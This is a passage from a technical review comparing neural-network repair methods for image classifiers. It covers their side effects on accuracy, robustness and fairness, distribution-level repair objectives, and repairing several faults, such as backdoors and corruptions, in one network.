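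In the sorting task, which has 19,530 possible inputs, retraining with extra examples of frequently repeated symbols corrected all five sequences of six identical symbols in every network tested, but increased the total number of failures. The extra examples seem to have displaced more varied ones from the training data. Testing only the five targeted sequences would have made the repair look completely successful.

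### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

Most tests of repair methods come from the methods' own developers, so the December 2025 comparison by You and colleagues is useful outside evidence. They tested 16 methods on five image classifiers, from LeNet5 for handwritten digits to DenseNet121 for ImageNet. They are not fully independent, because one of them, Jianjun Zhao, also co-wrote the papers on few-shot guided mix and DeepRepair.

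The faults were ordinary misclassifications. You and colleagues left out backdoors, and of the provable tools discussed earlier they included only REASSURE. They used half of each test set for repair and the other half for the final test, and ran each method three times. The repair sets held 1,976 to 25,000 images, many more than a few-sample repair set, although most of the images were not faulty. At the digit classifier's accuracy of 97.9%, its 5,000 repair images would include only about 105 errors.

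| | Methods that change the whole model | Methods that change layers | Methods that change neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of methods | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Errors corrected on test images | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Test images newly misclassified | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

The published formula for the second row divides by all test images, but the results make sense only as a share of the errors. Apricot's reported correction rate on the digits is over 70%, and the original network misclassified only 2.1% of those images.

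The averages make the whole-model methods look safer than they are. The study by You and colleagues gives no figures for the five runs that lowered accuracy by more than 10%, all by whole-model methods, so the averages must leave them out. Even so, these methods had the best results. In 63 usable combinations of method and network, only 11 repairs corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and ten of those changed the whole model.

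Results also worsened as the networks grew. Apricot raised the digit classifier's accuracy by 1.2%, but corrected only 2.6% of the errors of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images lack colour. Its ImageNet run was one of the five damaging runs.

### What the repairs damaged

Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier, changed many of the ResNet18's predictions but barely changed its accuracy. It corrected about 36% of the network's errors, equal to nearly 13% of all test images, but introduced new errors on about 12% of test images, so accuracy moved only from 65.54% to 65.48%.

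Methods that avoided new errors usually did so by changing very little. GenMuNN, which mutates suspicious weights, corrected no errors in four of the five networks. I-REPAIR corrected more, but newly misclassified 4% of test images on average and severely reduced accuracy in four networks.

You et al. measured robustness by slightly altering test images with adversarial attacks and counting how often this changed a correct answer. HUDD, which retrains on images resembling typical failures, was among the best methods for accuracy but made every network easier to attack. On the digits, REASSURE raised the attack success rate from about 81% to 89%, while Apricot reduced it to 23%. However, Apricot made a face classifier easier to attack. Editable Training did not reduce robustness in two networks, but it had ruined accuracy in the other three.

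Fairness declined less overall. In the face classifier, the gap between racial groups in true and false positive rates started at about 2.0 percentage points. 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to look for small changes to one part of a network, widened the gap to 2.9 points, and INNER narrowed it to 1.3.

No method was among the best on every measure. As a partial remedy, You and colleagues combined the predictions of the original and repaired networks, for example by averaging their confidence scores, which requires the operator to run both networks. In the face classifier repaired with Apricot, this reduced unfairness, new errors and the success of attacks while keeping accuracy fairly high.

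These results are a better guide to repairing errors on hard photographs than to removing a trigger. Ordinary errors have many unrelated causes, so a method has no single pattern to learn from them. But the side effects matter for all three targets, because a backdoor repair can also turn correct answers into wrong ones or make a network easier to attack.

### Objectives that come close to the distribution

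Repair papers usually measure success on unseen inputs, but few include it in the formal objective. No 2026 paper appears to require a repair to bound the error rate over a whole population of triggered or corrupted inputs, though two come close.

Sun and colleagues limit both the violation rate and the accuracy loss, but for attacks they compute both over finite sets of inputs. A network can therefore meet both limits and still fail on most other triggered images, so it must also be tested on held-out images.

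To preserve accuracy, Yang and colleagues use a loss defined as an expected value over the data distribution. Their algorithm represents the behaviour they want to change with only one pair of images, as the difference between the network's outputs for the triggered image and its cleaned copy.

Averaging the difference over many pairs, instead of using just one, would bring the objective closer to the real target. The operator would still only be estimating the average, and could accept a repair when a separate test puts the upper bound on the failure rate below the tolerated rate.

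### Repairing several failures in one network

A traffic-sign classifier could have a backdoor, fail in fog and break a safety rule about small changes to an image. The specification format of Ma and colleagues could express all three requirements, since it accepts any collection of points and boxes. But they tested backdoors, corruptions, adversarial attacks and safety properties on separate networks, and there appears to be no published experiment that repairs all three problems together.

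ProRepair and APRNN were both tested on repairing several regions of the same kind in one CIFAR-10 classifier. Each region was a box around one image, and each setting had 20 trials. ProRepair succeeded in every trial with 5, 10, 15 or 20 regions and four to ten dimensions per region. With five regions, APRNN succeeded in all trials with up to six dimensions but in none with eight or more. With 15 or 20 regions, it failed in every trial at six dimensions. More requirements leave fewer possible solutions to APRNN's linear program, and requirements for different kinds of failure might conflict even more than those for regions of one kind.

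In their trigger experiments, Yang and colleagues also put several versions of a failure in one network, but all of them used the same logo. Repair with one pair worked for every strength and position tested. It reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points in the strength tests and 0.4 points in the position tests. PatchNAS handled mixtures of up to 15 corruptions, but its results depended on the network.

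*DeepProv* (2025) reports that repairing a network against one adversarial attack often helped against others, but less so as the attacks became more complex. Its repair against FGSM, a simple attack that follows the gradient of the loss, raised a digit classifier's accuracy under that attack from 5.3% to 73.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points.

Running the repairs in sequence is simplest, but the second can undo the first because both change the same weights. An operator would have to repeat the held-out trigger test after the fog repair and verify any safety rule again after every edit. Combining methods may help when they correct different errors. You et al. found that Apricot and HybridRepair, which selects and labels new training images, corrected largely separate sets of images, but they left open how best to combine the two methods.

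Two faults can also make each other harder to diagnose. Li and colleagues planted pairs of faults in some of the models they gave their weight-editing agent. One pair inverted the images and stored a layer's weights in the wrong order. The other shuffled one layer's input channels and flipped the filters in another layer. They list such pairs among the agent's weaknesses because the first fault can mask the second. The second pair is weaker evidence of masking, since the agent also had trouble undoing shuffled channels when they were the only fault.
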